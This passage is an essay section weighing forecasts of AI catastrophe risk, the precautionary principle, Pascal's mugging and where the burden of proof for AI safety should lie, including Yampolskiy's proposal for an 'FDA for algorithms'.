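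The project was much better at finding out what people believed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance to AI surpassing people at nearly all cognitive work this century, and almost a one in three chance to it eventually doing terrible harm. Someone who knew only their 0.12% estimate might have called them deniers. The disagreement was mainly about how soon the danger would come and whether people would have time to deal with it.

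### Precaution without agreement

Several sceptics in the project thought that their own low forecasts justified action. One said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. Even a 0.12% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive would mean about ten million expected deaths.

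Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion from the precautionary principle. In the version he quotes, people should act to prevent serious or irreversible harm even when the harm is unlikely and the causal link is unproven. An advocate who argues this way does not have to show that critics are wrong, let alone in denial. Many AI researchers seem to think this way, since most of those surveyed want safety research prioritized more, even though the typical respondent considers a catastrophe unlikely.

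Similar reasoning can justify almost anything. *Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* (2025) discusses this problem as "Pascal's mugging", a term coined by Yudkowsky. Anyone can invent a disaster so enormous that even a minuscule chance of it seems to outweigh every ordinary concern. Yampolskiy's appeal to the "infinite value" of the universe invites this objection. If a loss is infinite, a one in a trillion chance of it counts as just as bad as a 10% chance, so nobody can use the calculation to decide which danger to deal with first.

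The paper recommends bounding the probability and the stakes, and looking for other hypotheses that would score at least as high, before letting such a calculation decide anything. Forecasts of 1% or 10% are not minuscule, and people routinely insure their houses against smaller risks. But insurers have records of past fires, whereas these forecasts are opinions about something that has never happened. The sceptics' final forecasts alone ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000.

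Precaution can also support opposite policies. Baum notes that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes, so a decision not to build one might itself be catastrophic. A person who followed the principle strictly would have to guard against both building superintelligence and failing to build it. It therefore matters how much each precaution sacrifices. A modest probability of disaster is enough to justify testing AI systems before release, but a permanent ban on AI research would sacrifice much more and needs a stronger case.

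The same distinction helps explain the disagreement over who has the burden of proof. Thorstad puts it on advocates of the singularity hypothesis, while Yampolskiy puts it on the companies that build AI. They can both be right, because Thorstad is asking what people should believe and Yampolskiy is asking what they should allow. Drug regulators, for example, make manufacturers test a new medicine without assuming that it is poisonous.

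But Yampolskiy sets his standard too high. He wants developers to show that an AI will be safe whatever it learns and however people use it, then compares this to proving that a pit bull is safe to everyone, which he calls impractical. Diethelm and McKee list impossible demands among the marks of denialism. Yampolskiy's idea of an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the US drug regulator, is more workable because the agency could set tests that a system can pass. A critic who thinks an intelligence explosion has a 1% chance of happening could support those tests without changing her mind.
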